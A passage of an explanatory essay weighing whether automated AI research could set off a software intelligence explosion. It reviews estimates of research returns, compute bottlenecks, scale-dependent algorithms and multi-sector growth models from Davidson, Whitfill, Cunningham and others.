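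Eth and Davidson allow for this by cutting their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 under recent conditions to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60% if no one deliberately slows progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) think the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise. They would rather see new experiments than more arguments from the existing figures.

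### What a year of data would show

An illustrative example suggests that, even once AI does all the research, it would take a while to settle the matter by observation. Suppose β is 1, hardware is fixed and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three months.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after about 23 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress slows indefinitely. The two paths take time to separate clearly. After six months, software has doubled 2.2 times in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. The figures are 5.3 and 3.4 after a year, and 10.8 and 4.6 after 18 months.

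People can't measure algorithmic efficiency precisely enough to easily tell 5.3 doublings from 3.4. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, so even with a decade of data the upper end is nearly three times the lower. In the example, the numbers of doublings after a year differ by a factor of only 1.6.

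The example probably makes the two cases look easier to tell apart than they would be. With β at 1, an r of 1.2 requires an unusually high λ of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden assume much less benefit from extra researchers, partly because they get in one another's way and partly because they must share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. In their model,

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

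where p measures how strongly the speed of progress responds to more AI labour. In the example p is equal to λ, but Davidson and Houlden's central value is only 0.3. With that value and the same first doubling of three months, an r of 1.2 gives 4.2 doublings in the first year and an r of 0.8 gives 3.7. At a constant r of 1.2, the model would take more than seven years to reach infinity. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but p has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice.

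### How Davidson and Houlden simulate an explosion

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far and how fast accelerating software progress would go by simulating what happens after an AI company fully automates its research. They suppose that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power stays fixed. The simulation's three main inputs are how much faster software progress becomes at the start, the initial value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

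Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Since the simulation attributes half of recent progress to software, software progress alone would be about 10 times as fast. A simple economic model gives 15, and other surveys give 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower central value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

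Their estimate of r begins with the computer vision figure and changes it five times.

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, from Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable, which doubles its value | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training, through fine-tuning and better tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
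| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is not far above 1, and the earlier ones range from 1.4 to 4, so a moderate change to almost any step would turn acceleration into a slowdown. To allow for this, the paper uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of the probability lies above 1, which gives the paper's estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration.

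The second step is especially important. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much research it can do, so they have to decide how many extra copies of an AI a gain in capability is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that halving the compute needed for training is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. This estimate quantifies Ord's suggestion that cleverer AI researchers might achieve more than the basic equation predicts.

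As a check, they also estimate r while counting only the number of copies a chip can run. They get a value between 1 and 2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this check leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together reduce r by 70%. Including them would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration on fixed hardware therefore seems to depend heavily on cleverer AI researchers being worth much more than additional ones.

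### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. By a common estimate, the learning a person does before becoming a productive adult takes about 10^24 calculations. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10^28, in which case training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Both figures are uncertain, so they allow for a gain of anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

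The brain is probably not the limit on learning efficiency either. It has about 10^14 connections, but at one piece of data per second it takes in about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per adjustable connection, which is far more data for their size. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with much more experience could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden note that brains may follow a quite different rule, so they use a range from tenfold to 100,000-fold. People also spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, and leaving those out might save another factor of three to ten. Better teaching material and learning algorithms could add more.

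They estimate that software could improve by six to 16 orders of magnitude in total after AI takes over the research. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals six to 16 years of recent AI progress.

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount every time software doubles and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress slows from then on, although most of the possible improvement is still to come. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might instead collapse much earlier, if further gains need huge experiments, or hold up until software is close to its limit.

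### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. They then compare the pace of the fastest period in each run with the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
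| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to its reasoning model o3. Since hardware is fixed in the simulation, all progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

In an illustrative run of their formula, where r starts at 1.2, p is 0.3 and the limit is 44 doublings away, the extra progress comes from the initial speed-up rather than from later acceleration. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. After eight doublings the time has fallen only to about ten days, and by the end of the year it has risen to more than a month. Software doubles about 26 times that year, which amounts to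 a little over three years of overall progress. If it had stayed at eight times its recent speed, it would have doubled 32 times. Placing the limit twice as far away gives about 35 doublings.

In a typical run, the initial jump in speed produces most of the gain, and the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down too soon. Starting with an r of 0.8 in the same example still gives about 15 doublings, or nearly two years of progress in one year. A government preparing for the first year after automation would therefore need to know the size of the initial jump at least as much as whether r is above 1.

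The more extreme outcomes depend on feedback. Ten years of progress can fit into one only if r stays high for a long time and the limits are very distant. Davidson and Houlden consider this plausible but unlikely. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a fundamentally new approach.

They also try a version in which AI's contribution to research builds up over five years. In this version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. It starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, so they give it a higher initial r and more room to improve. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new model barely changes the results.

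### How much rests on judgement

Most of the simulation's inputs are guesses informed by evidence, and combining them thousands of times does not make them more reliable. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a handful of researchers imagining a situation none of them had experienced. The estimate of r starts from a single measurement of progress in computer vision. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they have little faith in the exact numbers. But they defend the broader finding that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast.

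Proponents of this view are least sure about the limits of software. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author describes interviewing people about possible improvements beyond the brain, asking them to guess how large the gains would be, and having others review the results. The author also accepts the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

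Others expect the gains to run out much sooner. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Erdil also helped produce the estimates of r that the case for an explosion relies on, so someone can accept that software research has had high returns and still doubt that those returns would last once the supply of computing power stopped growing.

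## The view that computing power sets the pace

People who doubt that software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips usually give one of two reasons. The first is that researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas. The second is that many of the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. If either effect is strong enough, software progress follows hardware growth even when r is above 1.

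### More researchers, the same number of experiments

Suppose AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. How much software progress speeds up depends on how far the extra labour can replace extra experiments. A larger or cleverer workforce can design better experiments, run smaller versions and stop the unpromising ones early, but it eventually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

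Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its computing power per researcher by σ%. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

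Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the research equation. They replace research labour with a combined research effort, F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

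Davidson calculates what these ceilings would mean for AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving both inputs equal weight. The last column below follows that calculation, and the two before it apply the same formula to finite increases in labour. All speeds are multiples of the starting speed.

| σ | ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
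|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates of the substitution parameter ρ for labour and capital in the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between twofold and a hundredfold. Epoch AI took an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, and argued that a software runaway would then end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With σ at about that level, even unlimited AI labour would not produce the eightfold initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

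The value of σ also changes the condition for acceleration on fixed hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler equation.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ).
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a constant team of humans could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

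Even in the middle case, r would have to be above 3, because *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight on computing power at about two-thirds. The growth rates the paper uses for AI companies imply an r of only about 1.

When the supply of chips is growing, the equations also imply that a σ below 1 gives software a steady long-run growth rate, whatever the value of r. Once labour is abundant, F is a fixed multiple of K, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at r times that of experimental compute, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model. If r is 1.2 and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, software eventually improves 4.2-fold a year, whereas without the ceiling its growth would keep accelerating. Software still returns to this steady rate slowly, so the ceiling limits the initial jump in speed immediately but takes years to bring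 software fully into line with hardware.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at the companies that do the research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how much computing power per employee rose as wages went up relative to the price of computing power.

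The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour easily replaces computing power, and the equation puts no cap on progress.

But AI companies' largest training runs grew enormously over the decade, and researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was informative about a 2016 one. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

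The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, computing power became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as its price fell. If computing power had been hard to substitute for labour, they would have kept some of the savings and its share would have fallen. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Companies that devote a growing share of their budget to something whose price is rising presumably have trouble doing without it.

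A statistical reason to prefer the second version is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. The first version has better data behind it, but it is not very robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the critical value.

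The weakest data are on research computing power, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for the whole decade, but the second estimate depends on changes in that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

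Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The estimates give a reason to take the bottleneck seriously but very little idea of how tight it is. A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), derives conditions for a software explosion but leaves experimental bottlenecks to future research.

### Smaller and better experiments

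Davidson's most important reply is that computing power matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would therefore grow along with the AI workforce instead of staying fixed, as it does in the bottleneck argument.

In the equation, if better software raises the number of experiments as fast as it raises the number of AI researchers, A multiplies both inputs and F rises in proportion to A. The ceiling rises too, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

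A sceptic can answer that experiments have to be close in size to the largest training run. On a fixed stock of chips, a company that uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model of the same size can't run more of these near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that period, but it didn't.

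This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck but a weaker one against looser forms, because the number of researchers was also rising and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. The argument also assumes that the measured progress came from research and would have happened without larger training runs, which later evidence puts in doubt.

Davidson also questions whether estimates from the wider economy apply to a software explosion. The ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two in the settings they come from, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a small survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good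 as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks.

Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would be limited to less than ten times today's pace of software progress, and he has some doubts about any limit below 30 times. They could improve every part of the training process and come up with much better ideas to test. He adds that only one route to faster progress has to work. If large experiments are scarce, the researchers could concentrate on better training data or on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break up long tasks.

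These are judgements about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, where the bottleneck would slow an explosion only a little in its early stages and a lot later. That may understate the early effect, since the table shows that a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast at −0.2, compared with 32 times at zero. He puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year at 10% to 40%.

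### Algorithms that need large training runs

The second mechanism would operate even if experiments required no computing power. A new algorithm might help only slightly in a small training run but greatly in a large one. Researchers who had already found it would then still need more chips to get the full benefit.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past efficiency gains came from. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

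Most of the changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings would give a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less computing power than the older design.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. For most components, the gains stayed about the same. The exception was the move from the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, to the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. On their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power.

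Extending those curves to the notable models of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Reduction in training compute | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | Treated as constant |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 88% of the total, on a logarithmic scale |

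In small training runs, by contrast, algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold improvement. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, would give a 32-fold improvement in ten years.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training runs used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000, even if the curves still match the experiments at small scale. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better at large scale. However, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant tested.

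The record of steady software progress may therefore partly reflect hardware growth. When ever larger models with the same modern design are compared with LSTMs, their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year, but compared with ordinary Transformers, it doesn't grow at all. In the first comparison, hardware growth keeps increasing the benefit of an invention made years earlier, and that increase is counted as new algorithmic progress. This is one way hardware growth could have inflated the estimates of r.

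Even the 2.6-fold remainder may depend on scale. It includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites two other papers that put this gain at sevenfold and twentyfold in large training runs, and rising with size. Tillman also suspects that reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, needs a certain scale. A model has to succeed at a task now and then before training can reward its successes. No one has measured this cleanly yet.

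The shortage of experiments is a bigger problem when an algorithm's advantage appears only in large runs, because small tests will miss it. AI researchers with many ideas but few chips might therefore discard an algorithm as important as the Transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

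### What happens when software catches up with hardware

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a very simple model. Let C stand for AI capability, T for training compute and A for the level of the algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability equals effective compute, or C = A × T. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability in full as long as A is below T. Beyond that point there isn't enough training compute to make use of them. If T is fixed, capability stops at T², however good the algorithms become.

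The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose A starts at 1 and doubles every month, because AI now does the research, while T starts at 100 and doubles every seven months. At first A is the smaller, so capability is A × T and doubles about every 0.9 months. A catches up with T when

2^t = 100 × 2^(t/7)

which gives t = 7.8 months. By then capability has risen about 460-fold. From that point it equals T², which doubles every 3.5 months, so over the next 7.8 months it rises less than fivefold.

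Software progress raises capability (C) to the curve C = T² within months, where T is training compute. Capability then moves along this curve, a slow manifold, at a pace that only hardware can change. It grows at twice the rate of hardware, because adding training compute also makes better algorithms usable.

Faster research makes the gains arrive sooner but doesn't increase them in the long run. If A doubled about every two weeks instead of every month, it would catch up with T after 3.6 months, but from month 7.8 onwards capability would be identical in both cases. Someone predicting capability two years ahead could therefore ignore the software loop and count chips, but for a three-month prediction they would have to track the software loop instead of chips.

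The length of the fast phase depends on the compute headroom, here the starting ratio of T to A. The phase lasts just under four months if the ratio is 10 and more than 15 months if it is 10,000. In the longer case, capability rises about 200,000-fold before hardware becomes the limit. Nobody has measured this ratio for real AI systems, so even a model designed to make hardware the limit allows a dramatic takeoff on roughly the chips that exist at the start.

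### Would researchers find algorithms that need less?

Cunningham and colleagues do not present this as a forecast, and they suggest a reason why the past may be a poor guide. AI companies have expected to have many more chips every year, so they have looked for algorithms that work well on more chips. They had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs, although academic laboratories already do some of this work. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of hardware would have a strong reason to look for such methods. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. If it succeeds, the point at which hardware limits progress would move, and rapid progress could continue.

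It is unknown how well a search for methods that help small training runs would work. The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in such runs are not a fair test, because they tested methods that had become popular at companies with growing computing power. But there may also be fewer good methods to find for small runs.

Their study also leaves out some gains, because it covers only the computing power needed for basic training. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in basic training compute, though such models cost more to run. Other improvements make chips work faster without reducing the number of calculations. Whether these gains could sustain a long acceleration without more hardware depends partly on whether they, too, are larger at larger scales of computing.

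Tillman concludes that scale-dependence can also make a software explosion more likely. There may be far more chips by the time AI automates research, and if each level of computing power makes new algorithms possible, researchers could then find many that are useless today. Past progress in small runs would be a poor guide to the progress possible with those chips. Historical evidence would therefore be less informative both for and against a software explosion, and the amount of hardware available at that point would be especially important.

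### The measurement that would decide

The disagreement is over how much faster software improves when research labour grows many times over but the computing power for experiments does not. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Using AI labour would make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

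A trial has to increase labour by a large factor to give a useful estimate of σ. With equal weights on both inputs, doubling the labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.71, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.47 times if it is 2.5. No survey or realistic trial could distinguish these results. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 4, 10 or 35 times as fast. Companies could never hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but they can run that many more AI agents for a few weeks.

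The teams would also have to test their improvements at several scales, including close to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as those runs grow. They also conclude that nobody knows whether experiments do need this. If a hundredfold increase in AI labour made progress ten or more times as fast, and the gains held up in large runs, computing power would constrain progress only weakly, at least in the early stages. If progress levelled off at three or four times its old speed, the supply of chips would set the pace soon after AI took over the research.

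## The view that the loops accelerate together

The arguments about software assume that the stock of chips is fixed or grows at a steady rate, unaffected by AI. But AI can also make the stock grow faster, so some economists model the loops as a single system. They find that loops too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can sustain it together.

Davidson and colleagues' model, in which they found a singularity within six years, is the most developed of this kind. It represents the economy as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

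### Software and hardware together

The smallest such network has two sectors, software quality (S) and hardware quality (H), which here means computing power per dollar. Leaving out constants, their growth rates are

g_S = H^(φ_S) / S^(β_S)

g_H = S^(φ_H) / H^(β_H)

β_S measures how quickly software progress slows as software improves, after allowing for any help that better software gives to its own research. φ_S (phi) measures how much better hardware speeds up software research. β_H and φ_H do the same for hardware. If both βs are positive, progress in either sector slows down whenever the other stands still.

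Growth in this network is explosive if β_S·β_H is smaller than φ_S·φ_H. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose φ_S = 0.4, β_S = 0.5, φ_H = 0.3 and β_H = 0.2. If hardware becomes 1% better, software can improve by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8% before its growth rate falls back to where it was. Each 1% improvement in software supports a 0.3/0.2 = 1.5% improvement in hardware, so the original 1% leads to a hardware improvement of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2%. The loop gain is therefore above 1, even though neither sector could keep accelerating alone.

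In a larger network, an improvement can travel by many routes, so there is no single loop to follow. Economists instead put all the effects into an interaction matrix, a table with a row and a column for each sector. In the matrix Cunningham and colleagues use, each cell is the percentage by which one sector's speed of improvement rises when another sector's level rises by 1%.

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures the combined strength of all the loops. For one mix of improvements, the proportions stay the same as the effects pass through the network. In the two-sector example, that mix is a 0.76% improvement in software for every 1% improvement in hardware. When levels rise in this mix, the speed of improvement in each sector rises by 1.03% for every 1% rise in its level, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.03. When the eigenvalue is above 1, speeds rise by more than levels, so growth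 rates go up.

With an eigenvalue this close to 1, the explosion is very slow. In the example, hardware has to become ten times better before growth rates rise by 7%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

### Adding the rest of the economy

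The full model also includes research outside AI and the production of ordinary goods and services. After putting in estimates from past research, Davidson and colleagues find that growth is explosive if

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over. The subscripts stand for software research (S), hardware research (H), research in the rest of the economy (A) and production (Y).

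A simplified derivation, which is not the paper's own, shows where the terms come from. Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a share f_S of software research, software research effort rises by f_S percent. With returns to research of about 1, software eventually improves by the same percentage. Returns in hardware research are about 5, so hardware improves by 5f_H percent. Output rises by f_Y percent because AI also works in production, and by another 0.53f_A percent because technology improves in the wider economy. Companies spend part of the extra output on chips, so the number of chips rises in proportion to output. Better software, better hardware and more chips all increase the amount of AI labour. If these three percentage increases add up to more than 1, the resulting rise in AI labour is larger than the original 1%.

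In the six-year simulation, AI does all of software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The sum is then

1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33

which is above the threshold. If AI did 10% of the tasks in every sector, the sum would be 0.75. Growth would be faster than today but would settle at a steady rate.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
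| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |

Hardware research has by far the largest effect per task because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of other research. The paper's summary puts the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a production task, but the condition gives a ratio of five.

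The effect of automation also grows steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles long-run growth, and automating 13% makes it explosive. If each trip round the loops returns a fraction x of the previous gain, the total gain is 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) times the original. That multiple is 2 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.9, and it has no limit at x = 1.

### High returns that arrive late

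The condition for explosive growth does not account for delays. It shows whether the loops are strong enough to accelerate, but a 1% improvement counts the same whether it takes effect in a week or in five years. The model also leaves out the time needed to build factories and power stations.

This matters because the software loop has the shortest delay and the hardware loop has the highest returns. In the six-year simulation, the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.33. AI doing a twentieth of hardware research contributes 0.25, or about three-quarters of that margin. But better hardware takes a year or more to arrive in quantity, as do the extra chips that higher income pays for.

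In the first months after AI takes over software research, then, most of the margin would not yet be in effect. The software term alone is 1, so software progress would continue at the initial speed automation gave it. It would accelerate later, as AI-designed chips and AI-funded factories started to contribute. With everything else unchanged, adding the missing delays would push the singularity beyond six years or, if every improvement had a fixed delay, rule it out.

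If r is below 1 and chips grow at a steady rate, software growth settles at a multiple of that rate. It may not settle if AI also speeds up chip development. If software's coefficient were 0.5 instead of 1, automating all of software research and just over 10% of hardware research would be enough to pass the threshold. Software would still follow hardware, but hardware growth would itself be speeding up, so software growth would have no steady rate to settle at. A forecast based on today's rate of factory construction might then work for the next year or two, but could badly underestimate progress over a decade.

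### What each loop could do alone

Human history offers a precedent for growth through several linked loops. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, which allowed the population to grow further. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists five successive doublings of the world's population, starting from about 200 million in the year 0, which took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. A loop can therefore stop accelerating long before it reaches a physical limit.

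Forethought uses rough estimates of r to put the chance that each AI loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software chance is about even because r for software is around 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The estimate for chip technology starts at about 5, counting all spending on hardware research. If human thinking makes up 60% of that spending, the value for thinking alone is 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which might double the value to 6, while running out of easy improvements might reduce it to 4. Forethought lowers the estimate further because some experts think today's chip technology is close to fundamental limits, but it still considers a value comfortably above 1 likely.

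The argument that chip production also accelerates depends more on arithmetic than on research. If doubling the robots doubles what they can build, r is about 1, and any improvement in robot design raises it further. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but in the past new methods have more than made up for scarcity.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about production in general. If machines can do all the work of making more machines, growth rises sharply under almost any set of standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

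They also calculate how much a fixed supply of natural resources would limit growth. In their model, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people cannot produce more of. Today those inputs include labour and receive about two-thirds of income. If machines replaced labour, only natural resources would remain, with about 5% of income, and the growth rate would be about 13 times as high. So in this model, scarce land and minerals would prevent a true singularity but still allow a dramatic acceleration.

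When loops combine, Forethought adds up their values of r, which makes sustained acceleration more likely. It puts the chance that the three loops together sustain acceleration at 90%. If the loops' chances were independent, at least one would sustain acceleration about 96% of the time. Forethought's estimate is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. Both chip loops would weaken if extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, and all three would weaken if extra intelligence stopped speeding up research.

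### Tasks that hold back the rest

The low thresholds in the network model also depend on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, so enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, every task is a "weak link" that limits total output, however well machines do the others.

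They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while people did the rest as before. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
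| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ at 0.3, infinitely good AI for all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The bottom row shows that this result depends heavily on σ, as does the argument over computing power for experiments.

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can solve a system of equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations to solve.

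History suggests that growth depends on machines taking over new tasks as well as doing the same tasks better. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if no new tasks had been automated after that year. They then simulate the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation.

In the first simulation, machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. By 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever.

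In the second simulation, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

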